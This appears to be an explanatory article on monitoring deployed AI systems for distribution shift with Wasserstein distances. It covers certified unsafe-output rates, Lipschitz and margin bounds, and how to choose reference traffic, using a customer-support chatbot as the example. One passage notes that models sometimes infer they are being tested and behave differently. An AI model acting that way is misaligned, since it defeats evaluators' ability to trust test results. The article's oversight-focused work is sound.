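# Using the Wasserstein distance to detect when deployment inputs have left the distribution a safety certification was based on

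## What a safety certification covers and how deployment inputs can leave it

The 1-Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Operators of AI systems can monitor a model by using this distance to compare the inputs it was tested on with the inputs it receives in use. If the distance grows, the test results may no longer apply. This monitoring is needed because evaluators observe a model on a limited set of inputs, while the decision to deploy it depends on how it will behave on inputs that nobody has written yet. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the purpose of risk evaluations as inferring how models will behave on unseen queries.

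### The claim behind a certification

A safety certification is a statement, backed by an evaluation, that a model's rate of unsafe behaviour on a stated distribution of inputs is below a limit. Call that distribution P. It assigns a probability to every input the model might receive. If r(x) is the probability that the model responds unsafely to the input x, the certified quantity is the average

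R(P) = E[r(x)], with x drawn from P.

Because R(P) is an average, it can be low even when the model fails every time on some inputs, as long as those inputs are rare under P.

Suppose an electronics retailer tests its customer-support chatbot on 2,000 prompts drawn from P and finds 10 unsafe replies, a rate of 0.5%. The retailer has set a limit of 1%, but another 2,000 prompts could have given a different count, so it needs an upper bound on the true rate. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound of 1934, the highest true rate at which a count of 10 or fewer would still have a 5% chance of occurring. For k unsafe replies among m prompts, the bound is the 95th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k. Here it is about 0.85%, which is under the limit, so the chatbot passes. It would have passed with up to 12 unsafe replies.

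Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, apply the same bound to guardrails, which are filters that block malicious requests. Their filter is a general-purpose language model steered by a written instruction, and they certify an instruction only if the upper bound on its rate of missed attacks falls below a chosen level. On held-out test data, every instruction they selected this way kept its rate of missed attacks within that level. However, the test data came from the same pool as the certification data, and they state that the guarantee holds only under that condition, so a shift in the attack mix, the user population or the judging model can invalidate it.

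A certified rate is meaningful only for the distribution it was based on. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a program for bounding a language model's risk on each prompt. Using 300 prompts per task, it derives with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test are risky for each of five models, where "risky" means that the model outputs an address from a leaked set of Enron data with a probability above 10%. This figure applies to adversarial contexts of that kind and does not estimate how often the same models would leak an address in ordinary office work.

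Generalizing from the tested prompts to P already takes some statistical care. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals for the wider population are broader because they have to allow for the choice of questions, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the population. The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the chatbot's result from the 2,000 tested prompts to P, but no interval computed from those prompts extends it to Q, the distribution of inputs after release.

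Q will probably differ from P. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) names three weaknesses of traditional evaluations: they cover too little, their prompts are unrepresentative of use, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. To address these, it proposes testing new models on real conversations from production. This brings P closer to Q at release, but users can later change what they ask.

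### Covariate and conditional shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the outcome for each given input the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The pictures are different, but the rule for labelling them correctly is the same, since a cartoon cat is still a cat. In safety terms, the input distribution changes from P to Q while r(x) stays the same for every x.

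In the chatbot example, a change in the mix of prompts alone can push the rate of unsafe replies over the limit. Suppose 1,900 of the test prompts were routine questions about orders and bills, with 4 unsafe replies, and the other 100 were from customers describing an overheating device, with 6 unsafe replies. The rates are then about 0.2% and 6%. If a hot summer raises the share of overheating prompts from 5% to 20%, the overall rate rises to about 1.4%, even though the chatbot answers each prompt exactly as before. The overall rate exceeds the 1% limit once the share passes roughly 14%.

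In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs greatly by switching language. They asked six language models matched medical questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Two Hausa speakers graded the answers from 2 (correct) to −1 (actively harmful). Five small models of the kind that runs on local hardware averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The study is small, with 12 questions per language and 128 responses in all, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

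Conditional shift is the reverse case, in which the inputs stay the same but their outcomes change. For example, suppose customers regularly ask the chatbot whether they may leave a certain charger plugged in overnight, and it says yes. If the manufacturer then recalls the charger as a fire hazard, the same reply to the same question becomes dangerous, so r(x) rises for that prompt. An update to the model behind the chatbot could also raise r(x). Jawad and colleagues' list of threats to their guarantee includes both kinds of shift, since a new attack mix or user population changes the inputs, and a new judging model changes the outcomes for given inputs. Machine-learning researchers also use the name concept shift for conditional shift, as in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025).

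In practice, covariate shift and conditional shift often occur together. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) offers a method for splitting a loss of performance between them by varying the inputs while holding the relation between input and outcome fixed, then varying that relation while holding the inputs fixed. This requires data on outcomes as well as inputs. An operator who has only the incoming prompts can look only for covariate shift, because under pure conditional shift the input distributions P and Q are equal and every distance between them is zero.

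### Measuring how far the inputs have moved

Suppose P and Q are two piles of earth with the same total volume but different shapes. There are many ways to shovel the first pile into the shape of the second, and each takes an amount of work equal to the earth moved times the distance it travels. The 1-Wasserstein distance, or W1, is the least work needed, which is why computer scientists call it the earth mover's distance. The problem goes back to Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781 how to carry a pile of sand into a ditch with the least effort.

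For prompts, the "ground" under the piles must be a space in which texts have positions. An encoder model creates this space by turning each text into an embedding, a vector of numbers that places texts with similar content near each other. The retailer scales its embeddings to length one, so all prompts lie on a sphere and no two are more than 2 apart. The distance d(x, y) between two single inputs is called the ground distance. Here it is the straight-line distance between their embeddings.

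Monge required all the sand from one spot to go to one destination, which makes some problems unsolvable: no such rule can turn a single heap into two. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich removed the obstacle by letting each heap split, and the modern definition follows his version. A coupling γ of P and Q is a joint distribution over pairs (x, y) in which x on its own follows P and y on its own follows Q. It records how much probability travels from each x to each y. With Γ(P, Q) for the set of all couplings,

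W1(P, Q) = min { E[d(x, y)] : (x, y) ∼ γ, γ ∈ Γ(P, Q) }.

The coupling that attains the minimum is the transport plan. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, prove that a minimum always exists and that W1 is a metric. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, it is the same in both directions, and the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

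A toy version of the chatbot's hot summer makes the formula concrete. Put all routine prompts at the point (1, 0) and all overheating prompts at (0.28, 0.96). Both vectors have length one, and they lie 1.2 apart. P places 0.95 of its probability on the routine point and 0.05 on the overheating point; Q places 0.80 and 0.20. The cheapest coupling leaves as much as possible where it is:

| | To routine (Q: 0.80) | To overheating (Q: 0.20) |
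|---|---|---|
| From routine (P: 0.95) | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| From overheating (P: 0.05) | 0 | 0.05 |

Only the 0.15 of probability in the upper right cell moves, and it moves a distance of 1.2, so W1 = 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18. Pairing prompts from P and Q at random would move 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.23 of the probability, giving a larger average distance of 0.23 × 1.2 = 0.276.

Two other common measures of difference ignore how far apart the inputs are. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of inputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P is the average, over inputs from Q, of the logarithm of Q's probability divided by P's. If the extra 0.15 had gone to a new kind of prompt at (0.96, 0.28), only 0.28 away from the routine point, W1 would fall to about 0.04 but total variation would stay at 0.15. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,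 which was 0.14 for the move to the distant overheating prompts, would be infinite for this much shorter move because P gives the new point zero probability. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, give the classic illustration, in which P is uniform on a vertical line segment and Q is the same segment shifted sideways by θ. For any nonzero θ, total variation is at its maximum of 1 and the divergence is infinite, while W1 equals the size of θ. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*, prefer W1 for detecting unfamiliar data partly for this reason. The problem is constant with free text because two samples of prompts seldom share an identical sentence, so the total variation between them is close to 1 even if both come from P.

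A small W1 is reassuring only to the extent that nearby inputs receive similarly safe replies, and this can fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that when a language model rephrased harmful queries without changing their meaning, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. Any guarantee based on W1 needs an explicit limit on how much this probability can change between nearby inputs.

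The certification also requires the outcome for a given input to stay the same. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) builds this requirement into the ground distance. The distance is measured between pairs of an input and its correct answer, and it is infinite if the answers differ. Any shift with a finite W1 is therefore a covariate shift.

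### Lack of support and falsehood

A shift can "invalidate" a certification in two senses. The evidence may no longer cover the inputs that arrive, which leaves the certification unsupported. Or the model's rate of unsafe behaviour may now exceed the limit, which makes the certification false if it is read as a claim about current use. A distance between inputs can reveal a lack of support, but it cannot by itself show that the certification is false, because W1 depends on where the prompts lie and does not include r(x).

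The Hausa experiment shows the difference between the two meanings. All six models faced the same change of language, so any distance measured between the English and Hausa prompts is the same for all of them. Raters flagged 5% of the five small models' English answers as harmful and 38% of their Hausa answers, or 25% after settling a disagreement about unintelligible replies to emergencies. The sixth model, a large commercial one, fell only from 2.00 to 1.75 on the correctness scale and gave no answer that the raters judged harmful in either language. The English test results supported no conclusion about Hausa for any of the six models, but the large one still did well. Oladimeji and colleagues call a safety claim extended beyond the tested language "not false so much as inapplicable", though for the small models a claim of safety in Hausa would also have been false.

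The guardrail study provides a second case. Jawad and colleagues let an attacker try up to 100 variants of each attack and counted a success if any variant got through. Their certificate does not cover repeated attempts, but the missed-attack rate of one instruction they had certified at 10% stayed at or below 7% throughout.

A certification can also be wrong even if the inputs have not shifted. A 95% bound fails for up to one sample in twenty, so a model above its limit will sometimes pass on prompts drawn from P. The charger recall could also push the chatbot's unsafe rate over 1% while W1 stayed at zero. If there is a limit on how fast r(x) changes between neighbouring inputs, a small W1 caps how much covariate shift has raised the unsafe rate.

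To find out whether the chatbot's rate of unsafe replies now exceeds 1%, the retailer needs to grade its replies to the new prompts. If the retailer grades 2,000 replies to prompts drawn from Q, 12 or fewer unsafe ones would support a new certification, and 29 or more would show with 95% confidence that the rate is above the limit. Any count from 13 to 28 would be inconclusive.

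## How a Wasserstein distance bounds the loss of safety

The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the probability of an unsafe reply, r(x), can change between neighbouring inputs. It is the largest change in r per unit of ground distance, so that

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for every pair of inputs x and y.

For example, if L = 0.5, two prompts whose embeddings are 0.1 apart can differ by at most 5 percentage points in their probability of an unsafe reply.

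### Deriving the bound

The transport plan pairs each test input x with a deployment input y. Since x on its own follows P and y on its own follows Q, the difference between the two unsafe rates equals the average difference within the pairs:

R(Q) − R(P) = E[r(y) − r(x)] ≤ L · E[d(x, y)] = L · W1(P, Q).

The inequality applies the definition of L to each pair, and the last step is the definition of W1. Hence

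R(Q) ≤ R(P) + L · W1(P, Q).

The same reasoning works for any function with a finite Lipschitz constant. If the constant of a function φ is at most 1, the averages of φ under P and Q cannot differ by more than W1. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality is the theorem that the best choice of φ closes the gap completely:

W1(P, Q) = sup { E_Q[φ] − E_P[φ] : φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 },

where "sup" stands for the least upper bound. In the toy version of the chatbot's hot summer, the best φ is 0 at the routine point and 1.2 at the overheating point. It averages 0.06 under P and 0.24 under Q, and the difference of 0.18 equals the W1 of the transport plan. If the chance of an unsafe reply followed the same pattern as φ, multiplied by L, the unsafe rate would rise by the full L · W1.

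*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) states that the average loss is at most R(P) + L · ρ for every input distribution within a W1 distance of ρ from P. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) applies the same argument to controllers trained in one environment and used in another. Each controller has its own Lipschitz constant, so minimizing the bound favours controllers whose cost changes little when the environment changes.

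### The shift budget

The retailer knows with 95% confidence that R(P) is at most 0.85%, and its limit is 1%. The limit still holds after a shift if 0.0085 + L · W1 ≤ 0.0100. Solving for W1 gives the shift budget, the largest distance at which the bound still guarantees the limit:

shift budget = (limit − upper bound on R(P)) / L.

With L = 0.5, the budget is 0.0015 / 0.5 = 0.003. Moving 0.25% of the traffic, or 5 prompts in 2,000, to texts at a distance of 1.2 uses all of it. The hot summer's W1 of 0.18 is 60 times the budget. At that distance, the bound allows an unsafe rate of up to 9.85%, although the true rate in the example is about 1.4%.

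Most of this gap comes from L. In the toy version, the unsafe rate is about 0.2% at the routine point and 6% at the overheating point, which is 1.2 away, so the rate rises by only about 0.048 per unit of distance. Using that value for L would give a budget of 0.031, enough for 2.6% of the traffic to move from the routine point to the overheating point. The rest of the gap is an allowance for sampling error in the evaluation. If the retailer also knew that R(P) was exactly the observed 0.5%, the budget would grow to about 0.104. The share of overheating prompts could then rise from 5% to roughly 14%, which is where the unsafe rate actually crosses the limit.

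A larger evaluation recovers some of the budget. If the retailer tested 20,000 prompts and found 100 unsafe replies, the upper bound on R(P) would fall to about 0.59%, and the budget at L = 0.5 would rise to 0.0082.

The retailer cannot use 0.048 for L, because that is the slope between the averages of two groups of prompts, and L has to bound the slope between every pair of prompts. Even 0.5 is optimistic. Embeddings on the sphere are at most 2 apart, so L is at least 0.5 if one prompt never gets an unsafe reply and another always does. If two such prompts are 0.2 apart, L is at least 5 and the budget shrinks to 0.0003.

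### What the bound assumes

The derivation assumes that r depends only on the input as the encoder embeds it. Suppose a customer writes "Can I leave it plugged in overnight?" The answer "yes" may be harmless if the conversation is about a lamp and dangerous if it is about a swollen battery. If the retailer embeds only the latest message, the two cases have the same embedding but different risks. r(x) is then an average over both cases, and it changes whenever the mix of conversations does. Embedding the whole conversation helps, as long as the encoder keeps the details that affect the risk.

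The derivation also assumes that r is the same before and after the shift. A change such as the charger recall breaks this assumption without changing any input. Gokavarapu and colleagues therefore list covariate shift among their premises. They note that without it, the bound needs an extra term for the change in outcomes, and nobody can determine that term from unlabeled inputs.

Finally, L has to bound how quickly the expected harm changes between inputs, not just how quickly the model's output changes. Gokavarapu and colleagues bound L by the product of the model's Lipschitz constant and that of the loss. Their proof is mistaken because, when it compares the expected loss at two inputs, it uses the outcomes of the first input for both. For example, a chatbot that answers "yes, that is safe" to everything has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so the product is also zero. Their bound would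 then rule out any loss of safety under any covariate shift, even though the reply is harmless for some products and dangerous for others. *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025) avoids this problem in a similar bound on prediction error by using two constants, one for the model and one for the true outcomes.

### Why L is rarely available

A common way to bound the Lipschitz constant of a neural network is to multiply the constants of its layers. The product is a valid upper bound, but it can grow exponentially with depth. For example, 50 layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of more than 600 million. The exact constant may be far smaller, but *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that computing it is NP-hard even for networks built from simple ReLU units, so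 no known algorithm can do it efficiently for large networks.

*TRACE* (2026), a method for explaining changes in a model's risk under covariate shift, replaces the constant with an estimate. It measures how steeply the loss changes at each held-out example and takes a chosen quantile of these slopes. The estimate is easy to compute, but the loss can be steeper at other inputs, so the bound is no longer guaranteed. In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) makes the same objection to slope-based estimates in general, arguing that they are accurate only as the shift approaches zero and do not give a true upper bound.

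Even a perfect analysis of the chatbot's network would not determine L. L relates the harm of the chatbot's replies to distances between text embeddings, but the chatbot reads the text directly, and the retailer uses a separate encoder to produce the embeddings.

The problem is worse when each reply is classed as either safe or unsafe. If the chatbot also always gives the same reply to the same prompt, r(x) is always 0 or 1 and jumps at the edge of the unsafe region. If two prompts on opposite sides of that edge are 0.01 apart, L must be at least 100, and if such pairs exist at arbitrarily small distances, L is infinite. Sampling replies at random turns r(x) into a probability between 0 and 1, which can make the jumps smaller, but r(x) still differs greatly between rephrasings of the same harmful query, so steep changes remain.

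Chu gives a bound that holds even when the loss jumps. For each distance t, the method finds the largest rise in loss within t of any reference input, then draws the lowest concave curve on or above these values. The average loss can rise by at most the curve's height at t = W1, where W1 is the distance between the deployment inputs and the reference set. For example, let the loss be 0 for safe prompts and 1 for unsafe ones, and suppose that every unsafe prompt is at least s from every safe reference prompt. The largest rise is then 0 below s and 1 from s onwards, so the concave curve rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = s, and the unsafe rate can rise by at most W1/s. A single safe reference prompt at the edge of the unsafe region drives s towards zero and makes the bound too loose to be useful, even if all the others are far from that region.

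### Keeping a margin around unsafe inputs

A different inequality allows some prompts to lie near the edge. Let A be the set of inputs that receive an unsafe reply, and let A^s be the enlarged set that also contains every input within a distance s of A. For any s greater than zero,

Q(A) ≤ P(A^s) + W1(P, Q)/s.

Suppose (x, y) is a pair drawn from the transport plan. If y lies in A, then either x is within s of y, and so belongs to A^s, or x and y are more than s apart. The first event has probability at most P(A^s). The second has probability at most W1/s by Markov's inequality, because if a larger share of pairs were more than s apart, the average distance over all pairs would exceed W1. The probability that y lies in A is therefore at most P(A^s) + W1/s. This bound doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, so it holds even if r jumps from 0 to 1.

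Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, use this inequality in the scenario approach, a family of methods that fit a decision to a sample of cases and then bound how often it will fail on new ones. They call P(A^s) the adversarial risk, because it is the failure rate when an adversary can move every input by up to s. They bound this risk without extra test data by counting the sample points at which the decision fails, or only just succeeds, when the points can move in this way. A smaller count gives a smaller upper bound on the risk.

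A larger margin s reduces W1/s but increases P(A^s), so the user has to balance the two. Campi and colleagues recommend trying several margins and keeping the best result. This slightly lowers the confidence in the bound. If the bound for each of 30 margins fails with probability β, the chance that any of them fails is at most 30β.

They illustrate the method with 500 random points in a disc of radius 1. The decision is the convex hull of the points, the shape a rubber band stretched around them would take, and a failure is a new point that lands outside it. For shifts with a W1 of up to 0.001, the best of 30 margins s was 0.023, which bounded the failure rate at 20.9%. Only about 4 percentage points of this come from W1/s. To test how bad a shift could be, they moved the outermost ring of probability to the edge of the disc, which gave a failure rate of 7.2%. Moving only the probability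 just inside the hull to just outside it gave 11.8%. The bound was therefore less than twice the failure rate of a shift they could construct, which is good for a bound that has to hold for every distribution.

The failure rate can be much higher for the enlarged set than for the original one. In another test, Campi and colleagues used data from flights in which NASA deliberately stalled a scaled-down model aircraft. They fitted a band that should contain the aircraft's lift and put its ordinary failure rate between 0.27% and 3.17%. When each data point could also move by as much as flights typically differ, the range rose to between 4.8% and 12.0%. Designing the band for such movements from the start made it 18% wider and cut the upper end of that range to 2.93%.

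Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, apply the inequality to reachable sets, which are regions meant to contain the state of a moving system at each future step. They learned the regions from 1,000 simulated trajectories and tested them on 3,000 trajectories from a slightly different system, whose starting positions and disturbances were shifted a little and spread about 5% more widely, a change with a W1 of at most 0.0243. For all three region shapes they tried, the share of trajectories that left the regions stayed below the bound. They warn that W1/s can become large under bigger shifts unless the user adjusts the margin. Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach*, extend the same approach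 to a car park that sells storage in the batteries of parked electric cars, where drivers may leave at different times than in the past.

For the chatbot, the margin bound is valid but allows only a very small shift. Suppose the chatbot gives a fixed reply to each prompt, and none of the 1,990 prompts with safe replies has an unsafe prompt within 0.3. The upper bound on P(A^s) is then still 0.85%, and the budget is 0.0015 × 0.3 = 0.00045. This allows less than one prompt in 2,000 to move a distance of 1.2. If three of the 1,990 prompts did have an unsafe neighbour within 0.3, the count would rise from 10 to 13 and no budget would remain.

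The retailer would also struggle to prove that a prompt has no unsafe neighbour. It could let an attacker search for one, but as Gokavarapu and colleagues point out, a failed search does not prove that none exists. They also show that complete verification of a neural network can take exponential time, and that faster methods sometimes fail to certify a network that is safe.

### Randomizing the inputs

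Kumar and colleagues get round the unknown constant by changing the model. Before the model sees an input x, they replace it with a random variant drawn from a "smoothing distribution" S(x) centred on x. Two nearby inputs then have largely the same variants, so the model's average performance on them must be similar whatever the network does. More precisely, the two averages differ by at most the total variation between S(x) and S(y). If a concave, increasing function ψ of the distance bounds this total variation, then

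|performance under P − performance under Q| ≤ ψ(ε) whenever W1(P, Q) ≤ ε.

The proof again uses the transport plan. Within each pair (x, y), the performance differs by at most ψ(d(x, y)). Because ψ is concave, the average of ψ(d(x, y)) over the pairs is at most ψ of the average distance (Jensen's inequality).

If the variants come from adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, the function is

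ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2 σ)),

where erf is the error function, an integral of the bell curve. For small shifts this is close to 0.4 ε/σ, so the noise in effect gives the model a known Lipschitz constant of 0.4/σ. With σ = 0.8 that is 0.5, the value from the chatbot example, and a W1 of 0.003 can cost at most 0.15 percentage points. A W1 as large as σ itself can cost up to 38 points.

The noise reduces ordinary performance, and would ruin it on text embeddings. The retailer's embeddings have length one. If each has 768 coordinates, noise with σ = 0.8 in every coordinate has a typical length of 22, far larger than the embedding itself. The chatbot also does not read embeddings, so a version for text would have to rewrite each prompt at random so that similar prompts often become the same text.

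Images are more convenient because a few numbers can describe a change of colour. Kumar and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured distance by how much the colours had changed. A step of one unit in a single channel doubles its intensity. With σ = 10 in these units, a W1 of 1 can lower the accuracy by at most 4 points. They got better results with variants that erase the shift. One method keeps a single colour channel at random and rescales it, so earlier scaling of the channels doesn't affect the result. Its certified accuracy was 87.1% under colour shifts of any size. With random rotation of the hue, the certified accuracy was 87.9% under hue shifts of any size. Each certificate took about 25 seconds to compute from 100,000 samples and holds with 99.9% confidence.

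These results cover only the shifts that the ground distance allows. Because the distance between inputs with different correct answers is infinite, the proof does not need to account for changes in the labels. In the colour experiments, the distance between two images is also infinite unless one is a recoloured copy of the other, so a new photograph is infinitely far from every old one. A new prompt is likewise infinitely far from every old prompt if the only permitted change is a particular kind of rewording. No certificate of this kind covers the different mix of questions that the hot summer brought. Kumar and colleagues leave shifts in user preferences to future work.

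### Searching for harmful shifts

Stress tests look for a small shift that does much harm, rather than trying to prove that none exists. Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, describe their aim as finding the worst or most influential distribution within a Wasserstein radius, but their method solves a slightly different problem. The user chooses a new average for some feature, such as age, and the method finds the closest distribution with that average, measured by the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared distances. For a simple average, the solution moves every record by the same amount.

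Monteiro and Loubes tried this on census records of 48,842 people, with four models that predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. As they raised the average age, the share of predicted high earners grew until the average age was close to 50. Such curves show which features drive a model's output, but not whether the model gets worse. The altered records have no true labels, so they report no accuracy. The retailer would also find that an embedding moved by a fixed amount usually corresponds to no actual text.

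Chu's framework also includes a lower bound on the worst case, and its proof constructs a harmful shift by moving part of the probability of each reference input to a worse input nearby. Testers could do something similar for the chatbot. Suppose they find that 12 of the 2,000 prompts get safe replies but have a rewording 0.5 away that always gets an unsafe one. Replacing those prompts with their rewordings moves 0.6% of the probability by 0.5, so W1 is at most 0.003, which is within the budget. Yet the unsafe rate on the sample rises from 0.5% to 1.1%. The guarantee would be wrong because each pair shows that L is at least 2, which is higher than the guarantee assumed. Failing to find such pairs would not confirm the assumed L.

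### Certificates based on the Hellinger distance

Weber and colleagues dispense with both L and the ground distance. Their certificate uses the Hellinger distance H, which compares the probabilities that P and Q give to the same inputs. For discrete distributions,

H² = 1 − Σ √(P(x) Q(x)),

so H is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they have no input in common. For yes/no errors with a rate of e under P, the error rate under any Q within a Hellinger distance of ρ is at most

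e + 2C √(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e), with C = √(ρ²(1 − ρ²)²(2 − ρ²)),

provided that ρ² ≤ 1 − √e. The formula contains nothing about the model except its error rate.

In the toy version of the hot summer, H is about 0.168. If the unsafe rate starts at 0.5%, the Hellinger certificate guarantees that it is at most 9.2% afterwards, and the Lipschitz bound with L = 0.5 gives a limit of 9.5%. Only the Lipschitz bound depends on a constant the retailer had to assume, L.

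Weber and colleagues compared their certificate, which uses the Hellinger distance, with two that use the Wasserstein distance. They tested small neural networks on artificial data and shifted every data point by the same amount, so that they could convert one distance into the other exactly. One of the Wasserstein certificates soon became vacuous as the shift grew. Both became looser as the networks grew wider or deeper, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed. The Hellinger certificate also gave useful bounds for a large image classifier on ImageNet and for language models on restaurant reviews and sentence pairs, to which the Wasserstein certificates did not apply.

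The comparison assumes that the size of the shift is known, but measuring that size is the Hellinger distance's main weakness. Like total variation, it is close to 1 for almost any two samples of free text, and Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating it from data remains largely an open problem. W1 does not saturate in this way, although estimating it from samples has its own difficulties.

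### Exceeding the budget

Within the budget, and if the premises hold, the certified limit still applies. Beyond the budget the guarantee ends, but the chatbot may still be safe. Exchanging P and Q in the derivation gives a lower bound as well, so that

R(P) − L · W1 ≤ R(Q) ≤ R(P) + L · W1.

With L = 0.5 and R(P) at 0.5%, the unsafe rate in the hot summer could be anywhere from 0 to 9.5%. We could prove that it exceeds 1% only if the lower end of this range were above 1%, which can't happen when R(P) is below the 1% limit, however large W1 becomes.

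Whether the unsafe rate rises or falls depends on the direction of the shift. Suppose the extra 15% of prompts had been about gift wrapping instead of overheating, at the same distance of 1.2 from the routine questions and with an unsafe rate of 0.1%. W1 would again be 0.18, sixty times the budget, but the overall unsafe rate would fall slightly, from 0.50% to 0.48%.

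## Choosing the samples and the representation to compare

We got the W1 of 0.18 for the hot summer by comparing launch traffic with summer traffic and placing every prompt at one of two points. An operator with real logs has to choose which prompts to compare and how to turn each one into a point. Different choices can give very different distances for the same change in use.

### Hard test sets and ordinary traffic

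Safety testers often pick prompts because they are difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test set built around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that error rates on it do not represent average traffic. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), 17.8% of replies to the hard harassment prompts broke the company's policy. The estimated rate for conversations resembling ordinary traffic was about 0.056% of turns, roughly 300 times lower.

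Hard prompts are good for finding failures, but they are far from ordinary use even on the day of release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public chat log. The average similarity of sentence embeddings was 0.19 among benchmark prompts and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and user queries. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the user queries. Kaur notes that the benchmarks might still be close to real attacks, but knows of no large public collection of attacks to check this against.

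Suppose the retailer had tested its chatbot on a hard set in which half the prompts were about overheating. In the toy version, where the two kinds of prompt are 1.2 apart, the distances are:

| Samples compared | Shares of overheating prompts | W1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard test set and launch traffic | 50% and 5% | 0.54 |
| Hard test set and summer traffic | 50% and 20% | 0.36 |
| Launch traffic and summer traffic | 5% and 20% | 0.18 |

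Over the summer, the unsafe rate rises from 0.5% to 1.4%, while the distance to the test set falls by a third. A retailer that tracked only this distance would correctly think its test results were becoming more relevant, but might wrongly conclude that the chatbot was becoming safer.

The retailer therefore needs two distances. The coverage gap is the distance from the evaluation set to current traffic. If it exceeds the shift budget on the first day, the bound never extended the test result to real customers. The movement since release is the distance from launch traffic to current traffic. It can be compared with a shift budget only if the retailer has graded replies to a sample of launch traffic, because the budget is calculated from a known unsafe rate. Without those grades, a large movement shows only that customers now ask different things. By the triangle inequality, the coverage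 gap can change by no more than the movement, but it can stay constant even when the movement is large.

Grading replies to real traffic before release closes most of the coverage gap, but reweighting the test results takes less work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate in each category by how often that category occurs in WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations. Sexual content and violent extremism had similar refusal rates, but the estimated exposure to sexual content was about ten times higher because users ask for it more. Reweighting corrects the mix of categories but not the difficulty of the prompts within each one.

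Some monitors use training data as the reference set. SafeML, for example, compares a buffer of incoming data with a sample of the training data. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) tested it on traffic-sign recognition and simulated driving in *Keep your Distance*. Training data is a reasonable reference for a classifier tested on data from the same source. But a large language model has trained on so much text that most prompts resemble something in it, whether or not anyone has tested the model's safety on them.

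### Sampling the deployment window

The sampling method should match the certified rate. The retailer's 1% limit applies to replies, so every customer message should have the same chance of entering the window. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* samples user turns uniformly, so a conversation with forty turns has forty times the weight of a conversation with one. If the limit applied to the share of customers who ever receive an unsafe reply, the retailer would have to sample customers instead.

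A few heavy users can dominate a sample of messages. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, read representative prompts from WildChat and found signs that heavy users send repetitive, templated ones. If one reseller's script sent 300 of the 2,000 messages in a window, and each replaced a routine question at a distance of 1.2, the script alone would produce a W1 of 0.18. Recomputing the distance with at most one message per customer would distinguish this from a change across many customers, such as one caused by a hot summer.

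Messages in the same conversation tend to be alike, so a sample of 2,000 messages with several from each conversation carries less information than 2,000 independent messages. The usual correction divides the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of messages per conversation and ρ is the correlation between them. Kaur applies it to benchmark prompts written from shared templates. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 2,000 messages carry about as much information as 1,050 independent ones. The formula is meant for averages and is only a rough guide for W1. The retailer can avoid the problem by drawing one message per conversation and weighting it by the conversation's length, although this requires more conversations.

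Longer windows dilute short events. If attackers send 10% of one day's messages, at a distance of 1.2 from the routine ones, W1 is 0.12 for that day but only 0.004 for a 30-day window.

The age of the reference set also matters because inputs change with the seasons. Questions about gift wrapping return every December, so the retailer could compare December's inputs with those from the previous December as well as those from launch. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used traffic from a long period, partly to allow for seasons, but concluded that the most recent traffic might have predicted better. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this.

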